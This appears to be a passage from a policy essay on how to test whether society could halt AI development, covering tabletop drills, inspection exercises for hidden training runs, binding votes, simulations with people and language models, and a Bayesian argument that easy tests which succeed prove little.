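Officials, company lawyers and power suppliers could spend two days acting out the first month of a halt. Someone would read out a mock act of Congress, and the participants would have to say who does what. The organisers would measure how long it takes to find the data centres, issue the orders and confirm that training has stopped. If two agencies each think the other is in charge, or nobody can produce a list of the sites, the exercise will have revealed a problem to fix before a real halt.

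Such exercises can reveal real weaknesses. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated influenza pandemic, with other federal agencies and a dozen states. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and they ran short of supplies. Both problems recurred when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

Success in a tabletop exercise is weaker evidence that companies would obey a real order, because a company that agrees to stop training in an exercise loses nothing and faces no shareholder lawsuits. The June order is better evidence of obedience than any number of exercises, because Anthropic had a product to lose.

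A more demanding version would use real computers. Suppose companies agree to stop large training runs at 40 sites for a weekend, but the organisers secretly tell 20 of the sites to keep going and hide it. Inspectors then try to work out which sites are cheating. If they catch 14 of the 20, their chance of catching a cheat is about 70%. In the simple treaty calculation used earlier, a 70% chance would deter a state that valued undetected training at up to 2.3 times what it would lose if caught. The inspectors would also have to avoid accusing the 20 honest sites, because states won't stay in a treaty if they are regularly accused of cheating when they haven't.

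The estimate would probably overstate how well inspectors can find hidden training runs. A company that hides a run for a weekend as a favour to the organisers won't try as hard as a government that thinks its survival is at stake. The inspectors also already know which 40 sites to check, while the most dangerous cheat would use a site that isn't on their list.

### Binding votes

In September 1990 the Swiss voted on two nuclear power proposals on the same day. About 54.5% supported a ten-year ban on building new plants, and the ban took effect. Only about 47% supported closing the existing plants, so those stayed open. The vote distinguished support for a halt from support for a rollback more clearly than any poll on AI has, and its results were binding.

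A binding vote tests whether people still want a halt after a real campaign, when they vote in secret and have been told what they would give up. It can also test whether the state then carries out the result. If a majority votes for a halt and companies are still training larger models after the legal deadline, the attempt has failed. A majority vote against a halt doesn't show that a halt is impossible, because nobody has tried to carry it out.

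Even the Swiss success was easier than it sounds, because the ban stopped little that was likely to happen. The developers of the best-known planned station, at Kaiseraugst, had already given it up. Voters declined to extend the ban in 2003.

A vote in one town or state has the same weakness as a refusal to host a data centre, since the company can move next door. This can distort the vote in either direction. Some people will vote for a ban as a gesture, expecting to lose nothing. Others will vote against a ban they would support nationwide, because they don't want to lose jobs to their neighbours. A ballot could reduce the second problem with a clause like the one that would help the translation agencies, so that the ban takes effect only once a stated number of other states have passed it. The clause would also make the ban much harder to carry out quickly.

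### Simulations with people and language models

In a laboratory, researchers can create a majority that wants to give up AI, which doesn't yet exist in the world. They might have ten people play the translation agencies, pay them according to the results, and count how often all ten give up AI. They could then add a contract, or a tempting offer to whoever breaks it. The experiment fails to produce a halt if the players still can't hold one another to an agreement they all want.

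Researchers learn from these experiments how people respond to the payoffs the designers chose. Students risking ten dollars for an hour may be more generous or more careless than executives risking a company. The results are most useful for comparisons, such as whether a contract works better with a penalty, and are almost no help in estimating the chance that Congress will halt AI.

Language models can play many more parts. A researcher could simulate four years of argument and bargaining among a thousand voters, companies and ministers, with a model playing each one, and repeat the simulation with support for a halt at 20%, 50% and 70%. This would show how the simulated outcome changes with the level of support, a comparison researchers can't make by rerunning real history. But the simulation measures how language models behave, and nobody knows how closely that matches how people would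 behave in a situation that has never occurred.

The simulation can be checked against events it wasn't built around, such as the speed of the June shutdown or the executives' letter two days later, and it fails if it can't reproduce them. Those events should be more recent than the models' training data, since a model trained on accounts of Italy's ban can repeat what happened without being able to predict anything. If replacing one company's model with another's turns a successful halt into a failed one, the result depends on the choice of model and should count as weak evidence. AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because they decide how their models talk about restricting AI, and those decisions would affect the simulation.

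### Why a success counts for less than a failure

Most of these tests are easier than the thing they are meant to test, so passing one proves little. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a partial withdrawal succeeds with probability 0.95 if a full halt is reachable, and with probability 0.8 if it isn't. Someone who begins with even odds should then believe

after a success: 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

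after a failure: 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.20

A success raises the probability that a halt is reachable from 50% to 54%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. It would take about eight successes to offset one failure. On these numbers, seven tests in eight would succeed, so a country could hold such tests for years, see nearly all of them succeed and learn very little.

Ten successes in a row would raise the probability to 85%, but only if the tests were independent. Ten more suspensions like the one in June would share many features, including a hosted model, a substitute and an expected end. The second would therefore add little evidence to the first, and the tenth almost none. Similarly, voters can learn nothing from a hundred small laws about a veto that applies only to a halt.

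Harder tests are better. The numbers below are invented, apart from the results calculated from them, and all start from even odds.

| Test | Succeeds if a halt is reachable | Succeeds if it isn't | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending one new model for three weeks | 0.99 | 0.97 | 51% | 25% |
| Partial withdrawal | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Stopping all large training runs in one country for six months | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 31% |

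Passing the hardest test would be strong evidence that society could still halt AI, because a society that couldn't would rarely pass. Failing it would be weaker evidence against a halt than failing the partial withdrawal, because society might well fail the hardest test even if a halt were possible.

A failed test is less informative if the organisers don't record why it failed. Suppose one partial withdrawal in ten fails for an irrelevant reason, such as a fire in the building. A success still raises the probability to 54%, but an unexplained failure now lowers it only to 34%. Since failures carry most of the information in an easy test, the organisers should spend most of their effort finding out why a failure happened.

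None of the probabilities in these calculations comes from data. Someone who thinks a ministry's ability to manage without AI is unrelated to whether society could halt it should use the same figure in both columns, and then neither result would change their estimate. Writing the figures down before the test at least prevents people from deciding afterwards that a failure didn't count.

### What a credible report has to state

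"Society can no longer stop AI" and "we can always pull the plug" are both too vague to test. A testable claim would specify what share of which population wants AI halted or reversed, how long they would keep wanting it, and what alternatives they had, since support for a ban depends heavily on the other options. It would also specify whether the goal is a halt or a rollback, whether it applies to training, release or use, which countries it covers, and whether copies on private computers count.

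The report should set a limit on the losses that halting or reversing AI may cause, and name who would bear them. It should also give a deadline and say how long the result has to last, since nineteen days would be a success for a drill but not for a ban. It should list every test that anyone started, including those the organisers abandoned, with the conditions for failure they set beforehand. Finally, it should explain how much the hypothetical case differs from anything observed, and what a different but equally reasonable model would predict.

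Finally, the report should name the step that nobody has tried. Here is how a claim of this kind might look, with an invented wish, price limit and deadline:

- **Wish:** 60% of American voters choose a halt in a national ballot, with strict safety standards as the alternative, and still want it after two elections.
- **Scope:** Nobody in the United States trains a model above a stated amount of computation. Existing models stay in use.
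- **Price:** At most 1% of GDP a year.
- **Time:** Training stops within a year of the law and doesn't resume for ten.
- **Evidence:** Anthropic obeyed an order it opposed within hours. Furman's model puts the boom's contribution to American output at 0.6%, which is below the limit, though a financial crisis could exceed it.
- **Untested step:** Congress has never had to keep such a law in force while companies in China went on training.
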